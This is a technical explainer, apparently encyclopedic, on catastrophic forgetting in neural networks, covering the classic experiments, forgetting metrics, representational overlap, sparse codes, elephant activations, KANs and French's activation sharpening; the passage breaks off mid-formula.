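# Competitive learning and adaptive resonance theory as ways to limit catastrophic interference

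## What is catastrophic interference, and how is it measured?

Catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when an artificial neural network trains on new material. A network that learns to tell cats from dogs and then trains only on cows and horses may no longer recognise a cat. People forget more gradually, and learning one skill rarely erases another. Interference also makes networks more expensive to update. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, companies tend to retrain whole networks from scratch on old and new data together, because updating on the new data alone does not work.

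One family of remedies makes the units of a network compete to respond, so that each input activates and changes only a few of them. In competitive learning, only the winning unit, or the winner and its neighbours, moves its weights toward the input. Adaptive resonance theory (ART), which Stephen Grossberg introduced in 1976 and developed with Gail Carpenter, also requires the winner to match the input closely enough before it can learn. Both ideas are older than the experiments that gave catastrophic interference its name, and those experiments used networks without this kind of competition.

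### How shared weights lose old answers

That network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of simple units arranged in layers. The input units hold the numbers that describe an example, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each unit in the next layer, the "hidden" layer, multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a squashing function, commonly the S-shaped sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1. The output units then do the same with the hidden units' outputs. The weights hold everything the network has learned, and every example passes through the same weights.

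Backpropagation is the procedure that works out how to change those weights. The network produces an output for an example, and the training program compares it with the target. Take an output unit with activation $y$ and target $t$, and a hidden unit with activation $h$ that feeds it. The weight between them changes by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(t-y)\,y(1-y)\,h$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small constant and $y(1-y)$ is the slope of the sigmoid at that point. For the weights one layer down, the algorithm passes the errors back through the output weights, so that each hidden unit gets a share of the blame, and then applies the same kind of rule. Nothing in the rule refers to examples outside the current batch.

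Suppose, for example, that two hidden units feed one output, which adds up its weighted inputs. Item A switches on both hidden units and has a target of 1. Item B switches on only the first and has a target of 0. Both weights start at 0, and training on A raises them equally until they reach 0.5 and the output is 1. Training on B alone then lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the second unchanged. The output for B is now correct, but the output for A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

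With weights (0, 1), the network would have answered both items correctly. Alternating between A and B also leads to these weights. If the network trains on each item until it answers correctly, every round halves the remaining error on A. The network could therefore learn both items, and the order of training caused the interference. Van de Ven and colleagues make the same point about full-sized networks, which can learn two tasks through interleaved training but forget the first when trained on the tasks one after the other.

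### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Researchers knew early on that new learning would disturb old learning. As van de Ven and colleagues recount, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the effect might be mild, since many small weight changes could mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, found otherwise. ("Connectionist" was the usual word for models of the mind built from neural networks.)

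Their best-known experiment taught an MLP to add. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes the network as having 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Twelve input units coded the first number, another twelve coded the second, and the remaining four coded the operation. The network first trained on the 17 "ones" facts, 1+1 through 9+1 and 1+2 through 1+9, until it answered all of them correctly. Then it trained only on the 17 "twos" facts. Within five learning trials on the twos, its accuracy on the ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. By the tenth trial it was 1%, and by the fifteenth it was zero. Accuracy fell at the start of the second phase even on 1+2 and 2+1, which belonged to both sets.

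The interference is called "catastrophic" by comparison with human forgetting. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs made of a nonsense syllable and an adjective (such as *dax* with *regal*), and then learn the same syllables with new adjectives. Recall of the first list declined gradually, and people could still produce about half of it once they had mastered the second. McCloskey and Cohen gave an MLP an equivalent task, with extra inputs to mark which list the answer should come from. The network lost almost all recall of the first list before it produced any correct answers from the second. They tried different numbers of hidden units, other learning rates, longer training on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these brought the interference close to the human level.

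Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, confirmed the effect on recognition tasks, in which a model studies items in sequence and must later tell them from items it has not studied. The models rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Also, with further learning, their ability to tell studied from unstudied items either fell or fluctuated, whereas in people it improves.

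The addition result also replicated when Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network and ran it five times, with 16 ones facts and 16 twos facts that did not overlap. The average number of ones facts the network got right fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos facts, and to 2.8 after five. But they disputed how much the network had really lost and whether anyone would train it that way.

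### The stability-plasticity dilemma

This kind of interference is part of what Grossberg called the stability-plasticity dilemma, the problem of building a system that learns new things quickly without losing old ones. Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017) explain in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* that large weight changes let a network learn a new task but disrupt what it has already stored, while very small changes protect the old task but prevent the network from learning the new one. Fast learning and retention are each easy to achieve alone. A lookup table that stores every new item in its own slot never loses anything, but it cannot respond to an item it has not stored.

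Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, discuss the opposite problem in MLPs, "entrenchment", in which early items become so fixed that later ones are hard to learn. The slope term $y(1-y)$ in the update rule causes this. The slope is 0.25 at an activation of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99, so a unit wrongly at 0.99 changes about 25 times more slowly than a unit at 0.5 with the same error. When Mermillod and colleagues added a constant of 0.1 to the slope, the advantage of early-learned items disappeared from their simulations, although an earlier group had found that the advantage persisted after a similar change.

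### Measuring what remains

The first studies relied on exact recognition, in which the experimenter presents each old input again and scores the item as either remembered or forgotten. Under one common rule, an item counts as remembered only if every output unit comes within 0.5 of its target. McCloskey and Cohen also used a looser "best match" rule, which only requires the output pattern to be closer to the right answer than to any other possible answer.

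Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed detecting what lies in between by measuring *savings*, meaning how much faster a person or network relearns something than they would learn it fresh. Psychologists have measured savings in people since Hermann Ebbinghaus's work in the 1880s. After training their network on the ones and then the twos, Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained it on a mixture of the ones and new threes. Its score on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five. This rise does not establish savings, because the network did about as well on the threes over the first five passes. Better evidence is that it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes over the first 25 passes taken together. In a control run that started with the mixture, the two sets were equally hard.

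Children do not learn arithmetic in separate blocks; they keep practicing old sums alongside new ones. When Hetherington and Seidenberg gradually replaced old problems with new ones in training, the network still got 91% of the old problems right after 35 passes without practice on them. This is a real objection to treating the 1989 result as a model of childhood learning. It is less relevant when a network must retain a task whose data are no longer available, and later simulations produced some cases of forgetting with little or no savings.

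The measure has since come back into use. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) applies it to language models and notes that studies disagree on the right baseline. Some compare relearning with the network's own first attempt, and others with alternative associations or with a model that never saw the material.

Retention and savings can rank the same systems differently. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, trained small networks on two classes of handwritten digits, then on two others, then on each pair again, moving on whenever running accuracy had held at 90% for five steps. They compared four optimisers, which are rules for turning error gradients into weight changes. RMSProp had by far the best retention, measured as accuracy on the first pair after learning the second. Plain stochastic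 gradient descent had clearly the best savings, measured as speed of relearning. On a similar test with pictures of clothing, retention was below 0.001 for all four, so only relearning speed could distinguish them. Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting both measures.

They also describe *pairwise interference*, the change in error on one example caused by a single update on another, which can be measured at every step of training. In the toy case above, if we treat the training on B as a single update, the squared error on A rises from 0 to 0.25, so the pairwise interference is 0.25.

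Current work on continual learning, the field that studies training on changing data, mostly reports two summary figures. Let $a_{T,i}$ be the accuracy on task $i$ after the network has trained on all $T$ tasks. *Final average accuracy* is the mean of these values:

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{T,i}$$

*Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) uses this measure, for example. *Forgetting* is usually the drop from a network's best accuracy on a task to its accuracy at the end, averaged over all tasks but the last. Low forgetting can just mean that the network stopped learning. Suppose a network reaches 98% on task A, and after training on B scores 60% on A and 96% on B. Its forgetting is 38 points and its final average is 78%. A second network keeps its 98% on A but learns nothing about B, where guessing between two choices gives 50%. Its forgetting is zero, but its final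 average is 74%.

Kemker and colleagues compared each incrementally trained network with an MLP trained on all the data at once, which helps separate forgetting from the difficulty of the task. On photographs of 200 bird species, the MLP scored only 62.1%, so a sequential learner that scored 60% on the same test would have lost very little.

### Benchmarks and settings

Most of the tests use MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. *Split MNIST* divides the ten digits into five tasks of two. *Permuted MNIST* keeps all ten digits in every task but scrambles the pixels, with one fixed random rearrangement per task. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) and *Information-Theoretic Dual Memory System for Continual Learning* (2025) both use a sequence of 20 Permuted MNIST tasks. MNIST is an easy dataset, and Kemker and colleagues found that methods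 that did well on it did much worse on bird photographs and sound recordings.

The difficulty of such a sequence depends on what the network must output at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings, and split MNIST can be used for any of them.

| Setting | Does the network receive the task's identity at test time? | Question on split MNIST | Score from guessing |
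|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Yes | Given that this is a 2 or a 3, which is it? | 50% |
| Domain-incremental | No, and it need not work it out | Is this digit even or odd? | 50% |
| Class-incremental | No, and it must work it out | Which of the ten digits is this? | 10% |

*Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) points out that permuted MNIST fits the domain-incremental setting most naturally. Researchers can also run it under the other settings.

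The task-incremental setting is the easiest. Because the task's identity is known, a designer can give each task its own output units, or even a separate network, which eliminates interference. Class-incremental learning is the hardest, because the network must distinguish between classes that never appear together in training. For example, it has no 2s to compare with the 0s and 1s while it learns those digits, and the 0s are no longer available when it trains on 2s. In an ordinary MLP with ten output units, training on 8 and 9 also sets every target for the other eight units to zero, so backpropagation keeps pushing those units down. A network that ends up answering only "8" or "9", and always classifies those two digits correctly, scores about 20% over the ten digits. The same network might do far better if its choices were limited to the correct pair, so an accuracy figure means little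 unless the setting is also given.

In their standard form, all three settings also have clear boundaries between tasks, and many methods depend on a signal at each boundary. *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization* argues that such signals are biologically implausible and studies networks that learn without them.

### The usual remedies, and the codes behind the alternative

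Two remedies are the standard points of comparison. *Replay*, or rehearsal, mixes old examples into the training on new ones, much as the alternation between A and B did in the toy case. The old examples may be stored, which takes up memory, or a model may generate imitations of them.

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) keeps no examples; it estimates how much each weight mattered to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. In the form that Kemker and colleagues give, training minimises

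$$L(\theta) = L_t(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

where $L_t$ is the error on the new task, $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, $F_i$ is its estimated importance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Competitive networks instead act on the pattern of activity that represents each input, called its representation or code. For example, a hidden layer might have 50 units that are either on or off. In a *local* code, a single unit responds to each input, so the layer can distinguish at most 50 kinds of input. In a *distributed* code, most of the units take part, and there are about $10^{15}$ possible patterns. A *semi-distributed* code uses a few units per input. With exactly five of the 50 active, there are 2,118,760 possible patterns. Codes in which only a small share of units is active are also called *sparse*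 representations.

Two inputs have high *representational overlap* when they activate many of the same hidden units. Overlap can also occur at the input layer, as in the addition experiment. Each digit there switched on three neighbouring units out of twelve, so 3 and 4 shared two units, 3 and 5 shared one, and 3 and 6 shared none. Robert French argued in 1991 that overlap in the hidden layer causes catastrophic forgetting, and he proposed measuring overlap to gauge forgetting. Ashley and colleagues use a modern version of this measure, which multiplies the two activations of each hidden unit and averages the products over the layer. In their experiments it did not reliably agree with the direct measures of forgetting, and they advise against using it alone.

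## Why should less overlap between representations reduce forgetting?

The argument for sparse codes starts with a network that has a fixed hidden layer and a single output unit, which adds up its weighted inputs. Training changes only the weights leading to that unit. This arrangement is called a *linear readout*. Inputs A and B produce the vectors of hidden activations $h_A$ and $h_B$. If $w$ is the vector of output weights, the output for A is the dot product $w \cdot h_A$, which is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight.

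Suppose the output for B falls short of its target by $e_B$. One step of gradient descent on B changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\, e_B\, h_B$$

which is the earlier update rule without the slope term, because this output unit has no squashing function. The output for A depends on the same weights, so it changes too:

$$\Delta f(A) = \Delta w \cdot h_A = \eta\, e_B\,(h_A \cdot h_B)$$

A training step on B changes the output on A by the learning rate times the error on B times the dot product of the two hidden vectors. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, derive the same relation for other measures of error. The relation does not include A's target, so the step changes A's output by this amount even if that output was already right.

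### French's measure and the dot product

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, measured overlap slightly differently, by taking the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaging these over the layer. In his example, four hidden units have activations (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) for one input and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) for the other. The smaller values are 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1, so the overlap is 1.2/4 = 0.3.

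The dot product of the same vectors is 0.04 + 0 + 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.96. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 1 on B, one step raises the output for B by 0.108 and the output for A by 0.096. Further steps on B change the weights in the same direction, so by the time the error on B reaches zero, A's output has moved by $e_B\,(h_A \cdot h_B)/(h_B \cdot h_B)$. Here that is 0.96/1.08, or 89% of the correction that B needed. The third row of the table below is the two-unit toy case from the previous section.

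| Hidden vector for A | Hidden vector for B | French's overlap | Dot product | Movement of A, as a share of B's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.96 | 89% |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.36 | 100% |

In the second row, also French's example, the two inputs share no active unit, so training on B cannot change the answer to A.

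French suggested that interference is directly proportional to his overlap measure. This is correct when units are either fully on or fully off, because the dot product then counts the shared units, and French's measure is that count divided by the size of the layer. For graded activations, his measure is only a rough guide to interference. The first and last rows have the same overlap, but a single step on B disturbs A well over twice as much in the first row as in the last.

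If activations cannot be negative, the dot product is zero only when the two inputs have no active unit in common, so a designer using such units would want sparse codes. When activations can be negative, two inputs can share all their active units and still have a dot product of zero, as with (1, 1) and (1, −1).

The same dot product also lets a network generalise. If A and B are two pictures of a cat, a step that raises the "cat" output for B should raise it for A as well. A lookup table has perfect retention but doesn't generalise in this way, and French concluded that "you can't have it both ways". He aimed for semi-distributed codes, which are local enough to limit interference but distributed enough to allow generalisation.

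### How often random codes collide

Suppose each input switches on $k$ of the $n$ hidden units, chosen at random. Each of B's $k$ active units then has a $k/n$ chance of being active for A too, so the expected number of shared units is

$$k \times \frac{k}{n} = \frac{k^2}{n}$$

In a layer of 50 units with 25 active, two inputs A and B share 12.5 active units on average. With five active, they share 0.5 on average, and about 58% of pairs share none. If active units are fully on and $k$ of the $n$ units are active, fully learning B changes the output for A by an average of $k/n$ of B's correction. That is 50% with 25 active units and 10% with five. A wider layer also reduces overlap, so with five active units out of 500, the expected overlap is 0.05 units.

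These figures are for one pair of inputs, and a network may learn thousands of new items after A. With five of 50 units active, any one of A's units has a 90% chance of being inactive for the next item, but only a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) of being inactive for all of the next 20. French gives a larger example, sparse distributed memory, a 1988 design by Pentti Kanerva. It has about a million storage locations and writes each pattern to about 1,000 of them, so two unrelated patterns share about one location. French reports that old and new patterns still start to interfere at somewhat under 100,000 stored patterns, when each location holds nearly 100 patterns on average.

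A useful hidden layer gives similar inputs similar codes rather than random ones, and the items a network learns in sequence are often similar. In the 1989 addition experiment, similar items overlap even at the input layer. The problems 3+1 and 3+2 belong to different training sets, but they share five active units, all three for the first number and two of the three for the second. If each number's three active units were chosen at random from twelve, the expected overlap would be 1.5 units over the two numbers. Related inputs will therefore usually share more active units than $k^2/n$, the expected overlap for unrelated inputs.

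### Sparse codes that still forgot

In *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) tested sparse codes in a setting where the algebra above holds exactly. Their world model, which predicts how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions, is a linear readout from a fixed layer of sparse features. The encoder projects the input in random directions and divides each projection into bins, activating only the features for bins near the projected value. They tested this encoding on the simpler problem of learning a wavy function of a single number, from a stream of inputs that hovered around one value and then drifted to another.

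Greater sparsity reduced the error throughout, but gradient descent on these features still forgot earlier parts of the stream until only 40 of the 9,000 features were nonzero. Two random codes that sparse would share an average of 0.18 nonzero features. Liu and colleagues attribute the forgetting at lower sparsity to the chance that two codes overlap at all, which remains high even for codes that most people would call sparse.

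They then removed the forgetting without removing the overlap. Their method keeps two running sums over all past examples, one of the products of every pair of features and one of the products of features and targets, and solves for the weights that best fit everything so far. In the toy case, where A is (1, 1) with target 1 and B is (1, 0) with target 0, these sums are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

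and solving the two equations gives the weights (0, 1), which answer both items correctly. The codes overlap exactly as much as before. Overlap therefore does harm in combination with a learning rule that uses only the current example.

The exact method needs more memory. For 9,000 features, its first sum has 81 million entries, although sparsity means that each new example changes only a small block of them. The comparison is also a little uneven because gradient descent received examples in batches of 50. At the highest sparsity, gradient descent reached lower errors than the exact method.

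### When the hidden layer is learning too

In an MLP, backpropagation changes the weights into the hidden layer as well, and this opens a second channel for interference. For a small step, the change in A's output is approximately the learning rate times the error on B times the dot product of two *gradients*. Each gradient lists how much the output for that input would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. With one hidden layer, this dot product is

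$$h_A \cdot h_B \;+\; (x_A \cdot x_B + 1)\sum_i u_i^2\, s_{A,i}\, s_{B,i}$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the inputs, $u_i$ is the output weight of hidden unit $i$, and $s_{A,i}$ and $s_{B,i}$ are the slopes of its squashing function for the two inputs. The first term is the overlap from before. The second comes from the weights into the hidden layer, and the 1 inside it comes from each unit's bias, an adjustable constant that it adds to its input. (Lan and colleagues write the squared output weights as a separate factor, which is exact only if they are all the same size. Their argument does not depend on this.)

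A sparse code shrinks the first term but may not shrink the second, because a unit can have zero activation and still have a steep slope. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit with an output weight of 1 and the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that passes through zero. Input A gives the unit a total of 0, so its activation is 0 and its slope is 1. Input B gives it 0.5, so its activation is 0.46 and its slope is 0.79. The product of the activations is zero, but the second term is 0.79 even if the two inputs have nothing in common. A training step on B with a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 1 therefore moves A's output by about 0.08.

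This objection is strongest for functions like tanh. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs zero and is flat whenever its total input is negative, so a ReLU that is off contributes nothing to either term. The same is true of losing hidden units in some competitive networks, which set them to zero and send no error back through them. This protection holds only for small enough weight changes, because a step on B changes the weights of the units that B activated, and some of these may then switch on for A.

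Lan and colleagues designed an activation function to make both terms small. Their "elephant" function is

$$\text{Elephant}(x) = \frac{h}{1 + |x/a|^d}$$

where $h$ is the height, $a$ the width and $d$ the steepness of the sides. It is a bump with a flat top, and both its value and its slope are close to zero far from the centre. They proved that in the limit of very large $d$, two inputs do not interfere at all if their totals differ by more than $2a$ at every hidden unit.

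*Elephant Neural Networks* (Lan and Mahmood, 2023), the original version of this work, contains the clearest test. A network with 1,000 hidden units was trained on 200 points of a sine wave, once each, from left to right. Its mean squared error over the whole wave was 0.473 with ReLU and 0.446 with tanh. A network trained to produce sparse codes reached 0.406, and one with elephant functions reached 0.008. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 0.5, so the network with sparse codes retained only a little more of the curve than the ReLU and tanh networks did.

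That result does not isolate the effect of the slope term, because elephant units also respond to a much narrower range of inputs than the other units. A ReLU with a single input is active for every input on one side of a threshold, so distant points on the wave share many active units. One-dimensional inputs also suit narrow bumps unusually well, since a thousand bumps can easily cover a short line.

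The approach has also worked beyond this toy problem, in four simple control tasks where Lan and colleagues trained agents that could store between 32 and 10,000 past experiences for replay. Agents with elephant units kept performing well as the store shrank, while agents with any of the other activation functions got much worse. However, the width $a$ needs tuning, and there is no principled way yet to choose it in advance. The best value was around 0.1 for one Atari game and around 1.2 for another. The choice involves French's trade-off, because narrow units protect old answers but generalise less than wide ones.

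The slope term may also help explain why activation overlap did not reliably indicate forgetting in Ashley and colleagues' optimiser experiments, since their measure includes only the first of the two terms.

### Bounds for networks built from local functions

In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), each connection has a learnable curve instead of a single weight. The curve is largely a spline, a chain of short pieces, and training on an example adjusts only the pieces near that example's value. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Rahman, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out how much this locality should reduce forgetting.

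They define the *activation support* of a connection for a task as the range of values over which its curve is nonzero. Let $\Delta_{i,j}$ be the longest stretch that any single connection's supports for tasks $i$ and $j$ have in common. If it is zero for every later task, the network forgets nothing about task $i$. Otherwise, the increase in error on task $i$ is at most

$$F_i \le C \sum_{\ell} N_\ell\, L_\ell\, \Delta_{i,j}$$

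where $N_\ell$ is the number of curves per input in layer $\ell$, $L_\ell$ limits how steep they are, and $C$ is the largest possible error. If the supports are randomly placed intervals of lengths $s_i$ and $s_j$, the expected bound grows with the product $s_i s_j$. This is the continuous version of the earlier calculation, in which two random codes share $(k/n)^2$ of a layer's units.

This is an upper bound on forgetting, so a network with large overlap may still forget very little. Exactly zero overlap is also an idealisation, because the curves in a standard KAN include a smooth base function that is nonzero almost everywhere.

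Rahman and colleagues tested the prediction on five sets of addition facts, much like those used in 1989. For pairs of consecutive tasks, forgetting divided by overlap was nearly constant, between 0.61 and 0.64 for the finest splines. But all the overlaps were between about 0.5 and 0.7, a narrow range for establishing a linear relationship. Moving from coarser to finer splines reduced the overlap between the first two tasks by about 16% and forgetting by about 30%, so the relationship was not strictly proportional. A second test, which added up the overlaps with all later tasks, covered a wider range and gave ratios of forgetting to total overlap between 0.15 and 0.18. This second test is better evidence, though any quantity that grows with the number of later tasks would have fitted fairly well.

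The benefit did not carry over reliably to harder data. When Rahman and colleagues put KAN layers into a transformer, it retained small sets of CIFAR-10 photographs better than a version with MLP layers, but the MLP version did better on the more varied Tiny-ImageNet. They attribute this to the higher dimension of the data. In their theory, overlap scales as $r^{d_i+d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the dimensions of the two tasks and $r$ is the radius of the supports. That expression grows with dimension only if $r$ is greater than 1, and shrinks if $r$ is less than 1, so the experimental result is more convincing than the theoretical explanation for it.

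### Updates that hit what the old task depends on

The dot product of gradients, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), can also be used to compare whole tasks. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, compared the sets of directions that the gradients of two tasks span. In their analysis, forgetting depends on how closely those directions line up, how much the old task relies on them, and how much error remains on the new task. If the network already gets the new task right, training on it changes nothing, however large the overlap. Training on later tasks can also happen to cancel earlier forgetting. The analysis assumes that the gradients stay fixed during training, which is a good approximation only for some networks, typically very wide ones.

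Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, studied ordinary deep networks instead. They start from a network that has finished learning task A, so that small changes to its weights $\theta$ have almost no first-order effect on its error. The damage then depends on curvature:

$$\text{increase in error on A} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H_A\,\Delta\theta$$

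where $H_A$, the Hessian, records how sharply the error on A rises in each direction. For a linear readout and a single old item, putting in the update for B gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta\, e_B\, h_A \cdot h_B)^2$$

which is half the square of the change in A's output derived at the start. Overlap between hidden vectors is thus a special case of a more general quantity, the alignment between the new update and the directions to which the old task is sensitive.

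Peng and colleagues found that nearly 10% of the new task's update fell on the most sensitive 0.06% of directions. This alignment is larger than one would expect in a large network, where very few directions are sensitive. It persisted even when the old task was classifying photographs and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. The alignment made forgetting roughly a thousand times worse than a random change of the same size would have.

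Their explanation is that training on the old task leaves weight matrices that transmit only a few directions strongly. The new task's activations and error signals pass through the same matrices, so its updates fall mostly in those directions. In their mathematical model, the effect appears with two layers of weights but not with one. If this is right, dissimilar inputs do not guarantee dissimilar hidden vectors, which is another reason to distrust the $k^2/n$ calculation in deep networks.

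Experimental evidence supports this account. Gradient projection methods restrict each update to directions that should leave old answers unchanged, and Peng and colleagues extended this restriction to the error signals that travel backward through the network. On CIFAR-100 photographs split into ten tasks, adding the extension to one such method reduced the average loss of accuracy on old tasks from 8.4 to 1.4 percentage points, without making the updates smaller overall.

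The theory covers only the first training step of networks without squashing functions. Peng and colleagues leave open what sparse activity would do. They suspect it could concentrate the updates further, but also that a changing set of active units could keep the old task's structure from carrying over to the new one. Networks with competing hidden units depend on the second effect being stronger.

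### What overlap leaves out

Overlap determines how far a correction to one answer spreads to another. Whether this does damage depends on what the two tasks require. In the KAN experiments, learning to add 1 in binary also reduced the error on adding 2, 3, 4 and 5, because the same rule served all of them. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise in a small model that tracks individual *features*, which are input patterns that a network encodes as directions in its activity. In the best case, the new task never activates a feature, so the feature receives no gradient. This matches French's example of vectors with no shared unit. The worst case is a feature that both tasks use but that counts for an answer in one and against it in the other.

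Masip and colleagues also identify losses that can occur with no overlap at all. Many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A decay of 0.01% per step would leave an unused weight at 37% of its original size after 10,000 steps. A feature can also survive intact but point in a new direction, so that later layers no longer decode it correctly. Retraining those layers can recover it, so such a network should show poor retention but substantial savings in relearning.

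Forgetting also depends on how strongly the network represents each feature. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, built artificial data from 50 known features and followed each one through a sequence of tasks. Features faded fastest when the network represented them weakly and they overlapped heavily with others. Strongly represented features mostly survived, even with high overlap. The networks trained with replay throughout, and the study measured the strength of each feature's representation rather than the accuracy of the network's answers, so the results may not carry over directly to a network that forgets without replay.

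The same study found that sparser data led to *more* overlap. When each example contained only a few of the 50 features, the network represented them in shared directions, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other. The network had as few as five hidden units in one version, and nothing in the training discouraged sharing. A sparse code has to come from the network's design, which needs enough units and some pressure to keep most of them inactive. French applied that pressure with a method he called activation sharpening.

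## What did the first semi-distributed networks achieve?

Activation sharpening adds a step to the training of an ordinary MLP that nudges the few most active hidden units toward 1 and all the others toward 0. Over many passes, the network comes to represent each input with a few strongly active units and many nearly inactive ones. In 1991 this cut the time that a small network needed to relearn a forgotten item by about 80%. In 1994 French reported that it made relearning slower on a larger problem.

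### How activation sharpening works

The designer first chooses $k$, the number of hidden units to sharpen. French then repeats four steps during training:

1. Feed the input forward as far as the hidden layer and record the activations.
2. Calculate a sharpened target for each hidden unit, higher than its present activation for the $k$ most active units and lower for the rest.
3. Treat the difference between target and activation as an error, and use it to change the weights from the input layer to the hidden layer.
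4. Feed the input forward again, this time to the output layer, and apply ordinary backpropagation to all the weights.

The targets in the second step are

$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(1 - A_{\text{old}})$$

for the $k$ most active units and

$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,A_{\text{old}}$$

for the others. French set the sharpening factor $\alpha$ to 0.2, so each target lies a fifth of the way from the present activation to 1 or 0.

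Suppose four hidden units have activations (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3) and $k$ is 1. The targets are (0.68, 0.40, 0.32, 0.24), so the gap between the top two units grows from 0.1 to 0.28. The weight update moves the activations only a small part of the way toward these targets. With a learning rate of 0.2 and an input of 1, the usual update raises the weight into the first unit by 0.2 × 0.08 × 0.24, or about 0.004. Ordinary backpropagation then changes the same weights to reduce the output error, and may move them in the opposite direction.

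Sharpening should reduce interference through both the output weights and the weights into the hidden layer, because a sigmoid unit with a low activation also has a slope close to zero.

However, a new item's code starts out unsharpened and can interfere with earlier learning until it is sharpened. French therefore recommended a learning rate of 0.2 or less with a relatively high sharpening factor. In his preliminary experiments, lowering the learning rate while keeping the sharpening factor fixed reduced forgetting.

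He also hoped that extra training would make an association harder to forget. A standard network trained on an association 1,000 times forgets it as fast as one trained 100 times, whereas sharpening continues to strengthen the code after the network has learned the answer. For $k = 1$, he suggested that inhibitory links through which the most active hidden unit damps the others might have a similar effect. He saw no equally simple arrangement for larger $k$.

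### The eight-unit experiment

French tested the method on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. The network learned eleven associations, with some overtraining, and then a new one. He then picked one of the original eleven and counted the training cycles the network needed to relearn it, averaging over twenty runs.

The last two columns below are calculated for an idealised layer whose units are either fully on or fully off. The final column assumes random codes, so learning a new item B changes the network's answer for an old item A by, on average, $k/8$ of the correction made for B.

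| Units sharpened ($k$) | Average cycles to relearn | Possible codes with $k$ of 8 units on | Expected movement of A, as a share of B's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard backpropagation) | 330 | – | – |
| 1 | 81 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 58 | 28 | 25% |
| 3 | 175 | 56 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 326 | 70 | 50% |
| 5 | 346 | 56 | 62.5% |

With more than five units sharpened, relearning took significantly longer than with standard backpropagation. French stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the higher averages may understate the true relearning times.

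These figures measure savings rather than recall. When French first presented the old item again, the network's largest error on any output unit was almost always above 0.95, where 1 is completely wrong. He gives no separate recall scores for the sharpened networks. The experiment is therefore evidence of faster recovery from forgetting, but it does not show that the network could still answer correctly without retraining.

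The rise from two units to five fits the overlap argument. French found that relearning time generally rose and fell with the overlap between the codes for the eleven original items. An unsharpened layer tends to use about four of its eight units, which may be why sharpening four units made almost no difference.

Two active units probably did better than one because they allow more codes. One active unit out of eight gives only eight codes, so at least two of the eleven inputs must have the same code. Two active units give 28 codes. Overlap alone doesn't explain the result, since random one-unit codes would overlap less. The difference between 81 and 58 cycles is small, though, and could partly be due to chance.

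French's tentative rule for choosing $k$ follows the same reasoning. He suggested taking the smallest $k$ for which

$$\binom{n}{k} > \text{the number of inputs}$$

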